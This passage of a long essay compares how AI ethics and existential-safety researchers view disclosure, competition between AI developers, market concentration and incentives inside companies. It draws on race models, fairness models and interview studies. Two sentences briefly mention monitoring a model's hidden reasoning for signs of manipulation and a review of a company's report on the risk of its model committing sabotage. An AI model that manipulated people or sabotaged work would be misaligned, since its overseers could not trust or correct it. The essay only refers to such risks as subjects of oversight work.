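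His advice therefore depended on what a developer shares. He called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it didn't give away too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about goals and governance. Sharing code and scientific ideas seemed to him fairly harmless while advanced AI was far off, but dangerous once it was close. He was undecided about openness on capabilities, which helps society prepare but may also make the race worse.

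Secrecy about capabilities has its own dangers, at least between states. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

### The case for telling the public

Ethics researchers came to the subject through people harmed by software. In 2016 Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, learned that a state programme was cutting her home care from 56 hours a week to 32. A proprietary algorithm had calculated the new figure, and nobody gave her an explanation or a chance to object. Hundreds of other disabled people lost hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued and eventually won a ruling that the new system was erroneous and unconstitutional.

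A Houston school district used a vendor's software to help decide which teachers to promote or dismiss. No district employee could explain or reproduce its results. When the teachers sued, the vendor fought against revealing anything about how the software worked. The judge ruled that this use of the software could violate the teachers' right to due process, and the district settled and agreed to stop using the software.

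Whittaker and colleagues described both the Houston and Arkansas cases in AI Now's 2018 report. They demanded that companies selling AI to governments waive trade secrecy and any other legal claim that prevents a full audit, and they advised public agencies to insist on this before signing a contract. The Houston case supports the demand better, because Arkansas also failed to offer any real way to contest a decision, which the state could have done regardless of what the vendor kept secret.

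Competition matters in both stories, though neither mentions a rival company. The law protects trade secrets because keeping them from competitors is valuable. A vendor can therefore refuse to tell a teacher how it scored her because a competitor might find out too. If only one vendor gave up this protection, it would take a risk its rivals avoided. A government can put all bidders in the same position by requiring each of them to waive it.

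Other researchers designed documents that companies could publish without handing over their software. Gebru and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet records why someone assembled a dataset, what it contains, how they collected it and which uses to avoid. Mitchell and colleagues presented *Model Cards for Model Reporting* at FAT* in 2019. A model card briefly describes what a model is for and how well it performs, with separate results for different groups of people.

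### Can a company inform the public without informing its rivals?

A company can often disclose its system's flaws without revealing how to build a better one. If a vendor publishes that its face recognition system makes more mistakes with darker-skinned women, rivals may use this in their advertising, but they learn almost nothing that would help them improve on the system. Bostrom worried mainly about the release of code, algorithms and scientific ideas, which a model card can leave out. Developers could therefore disclose much of what the ethics community wanted without releasing what he wanted to hold back.

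The two aims conflict over training data. Whittaker and colleagues wanted companies to account for the "full stack supply chain" of an AI system, including where its training data came from and who did the labour. For a large language model, a detailed account also tells competitors part of how the model was made. The aims conflict over capabilities too. Publishing a test result that shows a model can write malicious software warns the public, but it also shows competitors how far the developer has got.

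An intermediary might avoid both problems. Bostrom suggested in a footnote that a trusted neutral party could monitor progress at rival organisations and help them coordinate. Whittaker and colleagues wanted outside experts to audit important systems and publish the results. A monitor like Bostrom's could keep most of what it learned private, which would have done little to satisfy the Houston teachers.

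### GPT-2 as a first test

In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2 in a paper but released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It also withheld the training data and training code. OpenAI said it did this because people could use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full one, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

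Many machine learning researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. They also complained that without the model, outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's claims or study the model's biases. For people who took the danger seriously, the problem was that the paper explained enough for others to copy GPT-2. OpenAI had conceded from the start that some groups could do this, and hoped that delaying the release would at least give people time to discuss the implications.

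Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, tried to copy the full model and announced that he would release it. He changed his mind in June after discussions with OpenAI staff and others, partly because he thought a habit of caution might matter more for later, more dangerous models. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, researchers from Brown University, released a full-size copy. They put the cost at about $50,000 and argued that withholding a model so easy to reproduce did little good.

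The delay therefore lasted about six months, as long as the pause in Bostrom's example, and it might have been shorter without one student's restraint. In November OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Either the delay had prevented misuse or there had never been much danger, and we can't tell which from this episode. The episode also only partly tests Bostrom's argument, because OpenAI said it was worried about misuse by the public and didn't mention protecting a lead.

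### From GPT-4 to open weights

In March 2023 OpenAI left the model's size, hardware, training data and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was then the more pressing reason and that the company's earlier openness had been a mistake. OpenAI did publish a long account of GPT-4's risks, which informed the public without telling rivals how to build the model. But outsiders had to trust OpenAI on much of it. Without the training data, for instance, they couldn't tell whether the model had done well on a test because it had already seen the questions.

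In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI hid this reasoning from users and listed competitive advantage among its reasons. It also thought the reasoning could help people monitor a model for signs of manipulation, so it was hiding text that might be useful for safety. The ethics community's claim that commercial secrecy would obstruct outside scrutiny held in these cases.

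The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, scores developers across the industry on how many of 100 listed items they disclose about their main model. Ten developers averaged 37 in October 2023. Fourteen averaged 58 in May 2024, after the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports and many disclosed new information. Thirteen averaged 40 in December 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Both the companies and the questions changed between editions, so the 18-point fall is at best a rough measure of the change in openness.

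Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models and with what effects. Rivals could learn from the data and computing figures, but knowing how many people a model had harmed would help them much less in building one. Competition therefore probably doesn't explain all of the secrecy. Companies facing lawsuits over copyrighted training data, for example, also have a legal reason to say little about it.

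Meanwhile other companies were publishing their models' weights for anyone to download, including Meta with Llama 2 and DeepSeek with R1. Even OpenAI published open-weight models in August 2025, though the best open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones. A company can publish a model's weights without documenting the model well, and Meta and DeepSeek scored only 31 and 32 in the 2025 index. Rivals can build on an open-weight model as soon as they download it. Outside researchers can test it freely, but they may still not know whose data went into it.

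Bostrom was partly right to expect that sharing would narrow leads. Google published the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it before Google had released a chatbot of its own. DeepSeek described how it had trained R1, and other groups began trying to reproduce the work within days. But secrecy hasn't preserved leads for long either. OpenAI never published GPT-4's design, and competitors had roughly matched the model about a year later. Bostrom had noted that ideas also spread when staff change employers, which no publication policy can prevent.

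### Would complete openness end the race?

Gan reached almost the opposite conclusion from Bostrom by assuming complete openness. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, they all work from the same frontier. A lab that does more research then advances its rivals as much as itself, so its chance of winning the commercial prize stays the same. With three labs, one lab's extra work brings its arrival forward by only a third as much as it would without sharing, but adds just as much danger. The lab therefore weighs danger against time as the labs would if they decided jointly, taking harm to others into account. The cut in hazard it requires to accept another month of delay falls from 8.3% to 0.25%.

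The disagreement comes partly from different assumptions about what labs can still do in private. In Bostrom's account, developers share their ideas but can get ahead by skipping safety work. In Gan's model, every lab spends the same fixed share of its computing power on safety, so none can gain an advantage that way. Bostrom was also considering modest increases in openness, which can narrow the gap between rivals without ending the competition.

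Gan lists three ways real releases fall short of the ideal: they are delayed, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals outside the arrangement can read whatever is published. The open-weight releases so far have clearly had the first two shortcomings, so they provide little support for Gan's result but don't count against it.

### Capabilities that rivals can't see

A developer may also use a model internally for months before anyone outside learns what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh added such a lag to their model of two firms that can either race or keep pace with safety. A firm's progress becomes visible to its rival only after a time L, when the firm deploys its new system. If it secretly starts racing, it can therefore build up a lead before the rival reacts. With safety advancing at a fraction g of full speed, the lead is

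L(1 − g)

If g is one half and the lag is a year, the cheating firm gains half a year of full-speed progress. Its rival then starts racing too, but can never catch up.

The longest lag that restraint can survive depends heavily on how dangerous racing is. Suppose that full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, that g is again one half, and that firms discount future profits at 12% a year. With no lag, the firms can sustain restraint if racing carries a constant hazard of at least 5% a year. Under Fudenberg and Koh's equations, restraint can survive a lag of about three months at 5.1% and about 17 months at 5.5%. At 10% or more, it can survive any lag. Racing remains an equilibrium in every case, so early disclosure makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. The model also treats a hidden system as harmless until its release, so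 it leaves out anything that might go wrong inside the company.

Information about rivals usually did harm in the 2013 model because teams chose their safety level only once, so they could use the knowledge that a rival was close only to decide how much to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose repeatedly and each can threaten to race if the other does, but the threat works only if each can see what the other is doing.

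They suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives one example of how much a company will disclose. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on how far AI was speeding up its own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing it as confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

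This is close to what Bostrom recommended, since the public learns how fast capabilities are growing without rivals learning how that growth is achieved. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, so readers have to rely on its judgement. They also can't tell whether each redaction withheld something a rival could have used.

Anthropic's earlier reports raised similar problems. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the unredacted text and discussed what Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from May, covered a report that had no specific redactions to comment on but relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models. METR didn't assess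 whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

The public version of Anthropic's next risk report, in August, was less candid than the private one. Brinsa (2026) compared their wording in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Publishing the 1.97 figure wouldn't have helped a competitor build anything, but it might have led one to work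 faster.

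## Whether more competitors help or harm

How a company responds to news of a rival's progress depends partly on how many rivals it has. Most existential safety writers feared a close race among several developers in which the winner takes everything, while most ethics writers feared that too few companies would control the data, computing power and talent without being accountable to anyone. A remedy for one problem could therefore make the other worse. Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging projects, because extra teams usually made the race more dangerous in their model, while critics of the big American technology firms wanted to break those firms up.

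### The fear of a few large firms

AI Now's reports from 2016 to 2019 repeatedly discussed the resources that AI required. Building a competitive system took large datasets, a great deal of computing power and scarce specialists, and a handful of companies such as Google, Amazon and Facebook had plenty of all three. These advantages also reinforce each other, because a popular product brings in data, the data improves the product, and the profits pay for more computers and higher salaries. A newcomer would therefore struggle to catch up even with a better idea.

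In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that competition can make surveillance worse. In Zuboff's account, companies like Google turn records of people's behaviour into predictions, which they sell to advertisers. Companies that compete to sell predictions need ever more data, and they eventually learn that the surest way to predict behaviour is to steer it. Breaking up Google might then produce several smaller companies that all do the same thing, so Zuboff didn't think antitrust law would be enough.

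Others had more faith in competition. The legal scholar Lina Khan argued in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017) that American antitrust law paid too much attention to consumer prices, because a company can charge very little and still have dangerous power, especially if its competitors depend on it, as many shops depend on Amazon's website. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed in 2019 to separate such platforms from the businesses that trade on them. Khan and Warren were writing about shopping, search and advertising, but their point about companies that supply their own competitors later applied fairly well to AI.

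### A model of unequal service

Elzayn and Fish (2019), in *The Effects of Competition and Regulation on Fairness in Data-Driven Markets*, asked whether adding firms, the obvious remedy for having too few, would help people whom machine learning serves badly. They presented the work at a workshop in December 2019 and the following month at FAT*, the AI ethics community's own conference. It is the main attempt from that venue to model competition mathematically.

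In their model, customers belong to separate groups, and a company buys data and trains a system for each. Buying more data for a group lowers its error ε, which counts only errors beyond those the best possible system of that type would make. With M data points, ε is proportional to 1/M^(1/q). In the usual case q is 2, so halving the error takes four times as much data. Apart from a fixed cost, reaching an error of ε costs γ/ε^q, where γ is higher for groups whose data is expensive.

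Take a monopoly first. A group of size μ contains some people who buy the product and some who go without, and the share who buy falls in a straight line as the error rises, at a rate β. The company's profit from the group, before fixed costs, is

μ(α − βε) − γ/ε^q

where α is the share who would buy if the error were zero. A small cut in error brings in μβ of extra revenue per unit and costs qγ/ε^(q+1). The company stops cutting when these are equal, so

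ε = (qγ/μβ)^(1/(q+1))

If two groups differ only in size, the smaller group's error divided by the larger's is therefore

(larger μ/smaller μ)^(1/(q+1))

With q = 2 and one group four times the size of the other, the ratio is the cube root of 4, or 1.59. The company buys two and a half times as much data for the larger group, without any prejudice, because the same improvement pleases four times as many paying customers.

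Now add a second company with the same costs. Everyone uses one of the two, and they divide each group according to their errors. The first company's share is

ε₂^ρ/(ε₁^ρ + ε₂^ρ)

where ρ measures how strongly customers respond to a difference in quality. When the companies are level, a small cut in error gains either of them μρ/(4ε) per unit. Setting this equal to the same cost as before gives

ε = (4qγ/ρμ)^(1/q)

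and the ratio between the two groups becomes

(larger μ/smaller μ)^(1/q)

In the example, this is the square root of 4, so the smaller group's error is now twice the larger group's. Elzayn and Fish's poster (2019), which has the same title as the conference paper, gives the same dependence on group size in both cases. The workshop paper's formula for two companies doesn't match its own proof when costs differ, but the discrepancy cancels out when costs are equal, as they are here.

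The gap widens because customers compare competitors with each other. A monopolist gains as much from cutting a group's error rate from 30% to 29% as from 11% to 10%. Competitors gain more from the second cut because it is a larger improvement relative to the rival, so they compete hardest for the group that already gets better service.

However, a wider ratio doesn't necessarily mean worse service. The table applies the same formulas to groups of size 0.8 and 0.2, with α, β and ρ all set to 1. The cost of data, γ, is 0.001 in the first two rows and 0.005 in the last two.

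| Data | Companies | Larger group's error | Smaller group's error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | One | 13.6% | 21.5% | 1.59 |
| Cheap | Two | 10.0% | 20.0% | 2 |
| Expensive | One | 23.2% | 36.8% | 1.59 |
| Expensive | Two | 22.4% | 44.7% | 2 |

When data is cheap, both groups gain from competition, but the smaller group gains less. If data is expensive, competition leaves the smaller group worse off than a monopoly would. The first case counts against competition if one cares about the gap between the groups, but not if one cares about how well the smaller group does.

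The two formulas are also hard to compare because Elzayn and Fish changed the customers' options as well as the number of companies. Customers can refuse to buy from the monopolist, but in the two-company version they have to buy from one of the companies, which weakens the penalty for bad service. In a variant with brand loyalty, where a company's sales fall linearly with its own error and rise with its rival's, each company acts like a small monopolist and the ratio stays at 1.59. Competition therefore fails to close the gap in either two-company version, but widens it only in the first.

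### When competition closes the gap

Elzayn and Fish did find that competition works if all customers switch at once to whichever company has the lower error, however small the difference. Each company then keeps lowering its error to beat the other, and they reach equilibrium only when errors are too small for customers to notice. If the two groups of customers notice errors equally well, they get equal service whatever their size.

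Elzayn and Fish considered this extremely unrealistic, since few people can measure a product's error rate. Software developers who buy access to language models perhaps fit the assumption a little better, because they can run the same test on several models and switch in an afternoon. But someone asking a chatbot a medical question in a language with few speakers may have no way to tell whether the answer is wrong.

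The model also fits language models imperfectly because it assumes that data about one group does not help a company serve another, whereas a language model trained mostly on English also gets better at other languages. The poster limits the argument to products like search and speech recognition, where company and customer both want accuracy, and excludes loans, insurance and predictive policing. The prediction that large companies will neglect small groups cannot yet be tested for language models, because companies publish too little about what data they buy and for whom.

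### Two ways to regulate

Elzayn and Fish compared two ways a regulator could constrain a monopolist, by limiting the ratio between the groups' errors or by setting a maximum error for every group. Both rules help the smaller group, but only the first makes the larger group worse off.

In the cheap-data example, a company ordered to give both groups the same error chooses 15.9%. This helps the smaller group but raises the larger group's error from 13.6%. If the regulator instead sets a maximum error of 15.9%, the smaller group gets the same service and the larger group's error stays at 13.6%. The company also prefers the maximum because, leaving out fixed costs, it loses 0.9% of its profit instead of 1.4%.

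A maximum on inequality still allows some of it, and a regulator has to know what level is achievable. If the limit is too strict, the company can't make a profit. As the market grows, with both groups growing in proportion, the loss becomes negligible relative to profit, but it doesn't vanish when the smaller group is tiny.

*The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about marketplaces where companies buy training data. In a small new market, a fairness rule can cost so much that the market never forms. The group the rule was meant to help can then end up with less data and less accurate systems. In a large, established market, the cost can disappear, and some participants end up better off. This gives regulators a reason to wait until a market is established, though by then the companies in it may be powerful enough to resist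 the rule.

### Fair companies in an unfair market

In Elzayn and Fish's model, companies are unfair because fairness costs money. *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz, 2025) showed that even if each company is fair, the market as a whole may not be. It used a common standard called equal opportunity, under which qualified people from every group have the same chance of a favourable decision. The loss of fairness depends on how closely the companies' decisions agree and how much their data overlaps.

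Suppose two banks each approve 60% of creditworthy applicants from each of two groups, A and B. If the banks make unrelated mistakes about group A, a creditworthy member who applies to both has an 84% chance of at least one loan. If they rely on the same thin credit records for group B and reject the same people, a creditworthy member's chance stays at 60%. An auditor who examined only one bank would see equal approval rates for the two groups and miss this difference.

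Approval rates can also differ between groups when the banks get different applicants. Suppose one bank approves 90% of its creditworthy applicants and the other 50%, again without favouring either group. If 80% of group A's creditworthy applicants go to the first bank and 80% of group B's go to the second, the approval rates are 82% for group A and 58% for group B.

These examples are a problem for algorithmic audits, which usually examine one company's system at a time. They also suggest that concentration among AI suppliers can do harm even when there are many banks. If fifty banks buy their decisions from the same supplier, a person the system misjudges could be turned away by all of them.

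Competing systems can also become too different from each other. Stanford HAI's *When Algorithms Compete, Who Wins?* (2020) describes research by James Zou, a biomedical data scientist. A system that attracts a certain kind of user gets more data from people like them, serves them better and so attracts more of them. Over time, each system specialises in a narrower part of the population and its predictions get worse on average. Users who find the right system may be served very well, but those who pick the wrong one or don't fit any of them are served poorly. Zou and colleagues found that having either too few or too many competitors could lower the quality of predictions users get.

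### More labs, more speed

Existential safety researchers cared less about who gets good service than about how fast the most powerful systems arrive. In most of the newer models in this tradition, having more developers leads to more haste. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of coming first, and safety, which makes disaster less likely but slows the firm down. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

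They also found a critical market size. In markets smaller than this, reaching AGI is worth more to a firm than it risks. In larger markets, firms expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off, but they keep racing because a firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a disaster. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

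Mergers between firms can make the race safer, but only in some circumstances. Adding a competitor can also help, for example when a cautious public project joins.

Gan got a similar result from a different experiment, in which each lab's computing power stays the same however many labs there are. Two labs use 11% of their computing power to make AI more capable and take 28 months to get through the dangerous period, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Adding a third lab raises the share of computing power to 50% and the risk to 75%, as in the original scenario. With four labs, the share reaches 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk reaches 81%. A fifth lab changes nothing because the share is already at its maximum.

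These illustrative figures assume that research at a given pace carries the same total danger whether two labs do it or five. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, each lab may slow down as others join, but in Gan's calculations the total risk still rises with every added lab, up to five.

Competition can also cause delay. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a company may launch too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or wait so that a rival makes the serious mistakes. Premature launches are more likely when companies' technologies are similar. This is a problem for the idea that having many competitors provides a kind of insurance, because developers who hire the same people and read the same papers tend to build similar systems.

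None of these models treats concentrated power the way the ethics community did. Gan's joint optimum leaves out the labs' customers and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Someone who expects a merged company to be unaccountable may find the merger much less attractive, even if it makes the race safer.

### The market since ChatGPT

How crowded the real race is depends a lot on what one counts. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured each part of the industry with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which antitrust authorities use. The index is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so ten equal firms score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. American agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

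The market for AI models is not close to a monopoly, whether measured by releases or by use. Based on the number of frontier models each organisation released in 2025, the concentration index was about 490, equivalent to about twenty developers of equal size. Based on use in July 2026, it was about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine, and the most popular provider had 19% of the market.

Both figures probably make the industry look more open than it is. The first counts releases, so a model that barely qualifies counts as much as the best one. The second comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch easily between models, so it leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly. Only a few companies have a realistic chance of building the best model. Five of the six companies that signed a White House safety accord in September 2026 were well-known developers of large models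 (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), and that list doesn't include Chinese developers.

The lead has changed hands often. GPT-4 held first place for most of a year on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024. Within the next twelve months OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI had all held first place, some of them more than once. The votes are a rough measure, partly because a company can tune a model to please voters, but a company that was far ahead would probably not have lost first place so often.

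The gaps between models narrowed too. According to Stanford's yearly AI Index, the difference between the best and tenth-best models on the same website fell from 11.9% to 5.4% in the year to early 2025. Open-weight models also caught up faster. Meta's Llama 3.1 roughly matched GPT-4 in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4 came out, whereas DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 about four months after OpenAI previewed it. The best open-weight models were still some months behind in late 2026, but many customers seem not to have minded. Akimitsu reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. Their share elsewhere was probably lower, since a service built for switching between models attracts customers who look for bargains.

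The price of using AI models fell sharply. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $30 for every million tokens (pieces of words) that a customer sent to GPT-4, and $60 for every million it generated. GPT-5, a much better model, cost $1.25 and $10 in August 2025. Customers lose some of the saving because newer models often write out long chains of reasoning, which customers also pay for. The fall was steeper for a fixed level of quality. The AI Index put the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a standard test at $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents two years later.

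Competition explains only part of the fall in prices, since chips also improved and developers learned to get more out of smaller models. The clearest case of rivals forcing prices down comes from China. After DeepSeek released a very cheap model in May 2024, ByteDance undercut the market, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97%, and Baidu made two of its models free within hours of Alibaba's announcement. Customers benefited, as standard economic theory would predict. But Khan argued that companies can charge low prices and still hold a great deal of power, so cheap models don't resolve the ethics community's complaint.

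Several developers have run close together, as the existential safety community pictured, but so far no winner has taken everything. Short leads and falling prices fit the perpetual race that Askell and colleagues described.

Ethics writers were wrong, or at least premature, about how hard it would be for newcomers to enter. OpenAI and Anthropic had no search engine or social network to supply personal data, and they trained their early models mainly on text that anyone could find online. Their success also influenced an antitrust case against Google. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but a year later he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had become a serious competitive threat.

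### Many models, few suppliers

However, the newcomers did need computing power, and on this point the ethics writers' expectation looks much better. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. Amazon and Google later invested in Anthropic and rented computers to it, though Google also competed with it through Gemini. Some challengers didn't stay independent. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, and Google rehired the founders of Character.AI, both young chatbot companies. Microsoft and Google also paid to license the companies' technology, so they got much of what a takeover would have given them.

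Akimitsu's figures for the rest of the supply chain show how quickly the choice narrows. The last column divides 10,000 by the index.

| Part of the industry | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of models | 19% (one provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
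| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

A single firm, Nvidia, also supplied about 86% of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. Akimitsu gives no index for these, but Nvidia's share alone implies an index of at least 7,400. Even DeepSeek, which became famous for training its models cheaply, trained them on Nvidia chips.

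Many AI developers can compete fiercely even when their chips come from a supplier with no serious rivals. Such a supplier earns more from a dozen customers bidding for its chips than from one customer large enough to bargain or to design its own. Nvidia therefore has a good reason to want many AI developers, and it has invested in several. Part of what developers spend on racing each other becomes the supplier's profit.

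The supplier still has power over them. It can charge more, decide who gets scarce chips first, or refuse to sell. Which of these matters most depends on the input's share of the final cost. As Akimitsu explains, a small percentage rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by that percentage times the input's share of the cost. If chips make up half the cost of a training run, a 10% price rise adds about 5%. Gallium, a metal used in chipmaking, makes up so little of a chip's cost that even a large price rise would barely change that cost, but a manufacturer that can't get any has nothing to sell. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium and banned exports of it to the United States in 2024, which US antitrust authorities can do little about.

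Akimitsu complains that most of the debate about competition in AI is about models, the least concentrated part of the industry. That is only partly true of the ethics community. AI Now had asked about whole supply chains, and in 2018 Crawford and the artist Vladan Joler traced an Amazon smart speaker back to the mines that supplied its lithium. They were more interested in workers and the environment than in market shares, but they did look beyond models to the more concentrated parts of the industry. Their community's expectation of concentrated power was right about computing power but has so far been wrong about models.

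High concentration also isn't proof of abuse. A firm may have a large share because its product is better, and economists who study competition warn against inferring market power from a concentration index alone. ASML is the only maker of its machines partly because they are extraordinarily difficult to build. Some AI governance researchers see an advantage in concentration, because a government that wants to know who is training very large models can start by asking a few chip suppliers, which is much easier than keeping track of thousands of small ones.

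## Pressure inside companies

In the race models, each developer picks a level of safety as if one person were in charge. In a real company, that level results from many people's decisions. An engineer decides whether to mention a flaw, a product manager whether to delay a launch to fix it, and a director whether to pay for people who look for flaws. Few of them deal with a rival directly. They respond to sales targets, budgets, promotion rules and bosses who answer to investors. Ethics researchers documented these pressures, which the race models left out.

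Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a company $1 million in lost sales and remove a 5% chance of a $40 million scandal. The testing is worth $2 million to the company, so the company should do it. But the product manager loses a $20,000 bonus if the launch is late. If the scandal happens, there is perhaps a one in four chance that she will still be there to take the blame, which would cost her $100,000. The testing is therefore worth only $1,250 to her (5% × 1/4 × $100,000), much less than her bonus, so she launches without it. Doubling the company's loss from a scandal wouldn't change her decision unless the company also changed how it pays her. Remedies that change the company's incentives, such as a windfall clause, may therefore not affect the person who decides.

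### The people who own ethics

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) was the ethics community's fullest account of these pressures. The researchers interviewed 17 people at well-known technology companies, each with more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or large office in California. Two interviewees were outspoken employees who managed nobody, and the others led teams or had some responsibility for ethics in their jobs. The researchers also drew on their own fieldwork, including meetings where ethics owners from different companies shared their experiences.

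At nearly all of these meetings, people discussed how hard it was to get any measure of ethics into annual staff reviews. One ethics owner said that companies reward employees for revenue, product launches and user engagement such as clicks, all of which are tied to the share price. Investors added to the pressure because they wanted very fast growth and often held most of the board seats. A company could therefore become enormous before it had any process for considering harm. By then, the discussion was mainly about avoiding losses, and one interviewee said that ethics can save a company a lot of money but never makes it any.

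Metcalf and colleagues traced these habits to three beliefs, which they called the industry's logics. The first is meritocracy, the belief that successful people have earned their positions through ability. It encourages engineers to trust their own judgement about harm and to dismiss politicians who get technical details wrong. The second is technological solutionism, the belief that technology can fix social problems, which turns ethics into a search for the right checklist or software tool. Moss pointed out at a seminar, described in Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), that many of the most stubborn harms come from products that work exactly as intended, which no such tool would catch.

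The last belief, market fundamentalism, is that an unrestricted market will find and reward the best ideas. Ethics owners working under this belief proposed only measures that wouldn't hurt profits. One executive also pointed to rivals, saying that if his company followed rules that didn't really exist, "we're at a disadvantage". His reasoning is the same as that of the two developers in the example who cut their testing.

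Companies also copied each other. They rarely talked about products they had decided not to launch, so other companies saw mainly the public scandals and the announcements that followed. They then prepared for the same scandals and made similar announcements, while the whole industry kept overlooking more ordinary harms. Metcalf and colleagues called this "blinkered isomorphism". It differs from a race to the bottom because no company has to lower its standards in response to a rival. Copying can also raise standards, and one ethics owner described her aim as a race to the top.

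Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of this was. The interviewees also had a reason to blame the system for their own slow progress. The remark about being at a disadvantage is the study's only direct quotation about rivals who ignore the rules, and it comes without an example of a precaution the company dropped.

### What fairness practitioners reported

Studies of people lower down the hierarchy found much the same incentives. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten large companies and surveyed a wider group of 267 practitioners. Asked how much their team prioritised fairness, 36% of respondents answered "not at all" and 21% answered "a lot" or "a great deal". Most interviewees said their organisation didn't generally reward work on fairness, and they often did it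 in their own time. Teams looked for security flaws in advance but usually waited for customers or journalists to find unfairness. Of the respondents whose team had never found any fairness problems, 80% suspected it had missed some.

These figures may even be too favourable. Holstein and colleagues deliberately approached teams whose products had been in the news for bias, and such teams probably cared more about fairness than most.

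Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Eleven of the 26 worked on responsible AI as volunteers, on top of their official jobs, and some risked their careers by doing so. Interviewees most often said that their employer judged them on work that brought in revenue. Their organisations usually acted only after pressure from outside, above all from the press. Some employees used this by asking in meetings what would happen if the investigative newsroom ProPublica found out.

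Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, worked with 48 practitioners from 12 companies to design a fairness checklist. The clearest statement about rivals in any of these studies came from a participant who was paid to go fast and went as fast as they could without doing harm. If their company spent three years on a product, they said, "We will die. Our competitors are on a weekly cadence." Others feared that raising fairness problems would damage their careers. One wanted a "big red button" that anybody could press to stop a launch without becoming known as a troublemaker.

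Participants hoped a checklist would help because teams short of time first drop whatever isn't part of an official process. They also worried that colleagues would tick the boxes without thinking. A message from senior leadership could achieve more than a checklist. When one company's chief technology officer told staff to think about ethics, a participant said, "that was magic".

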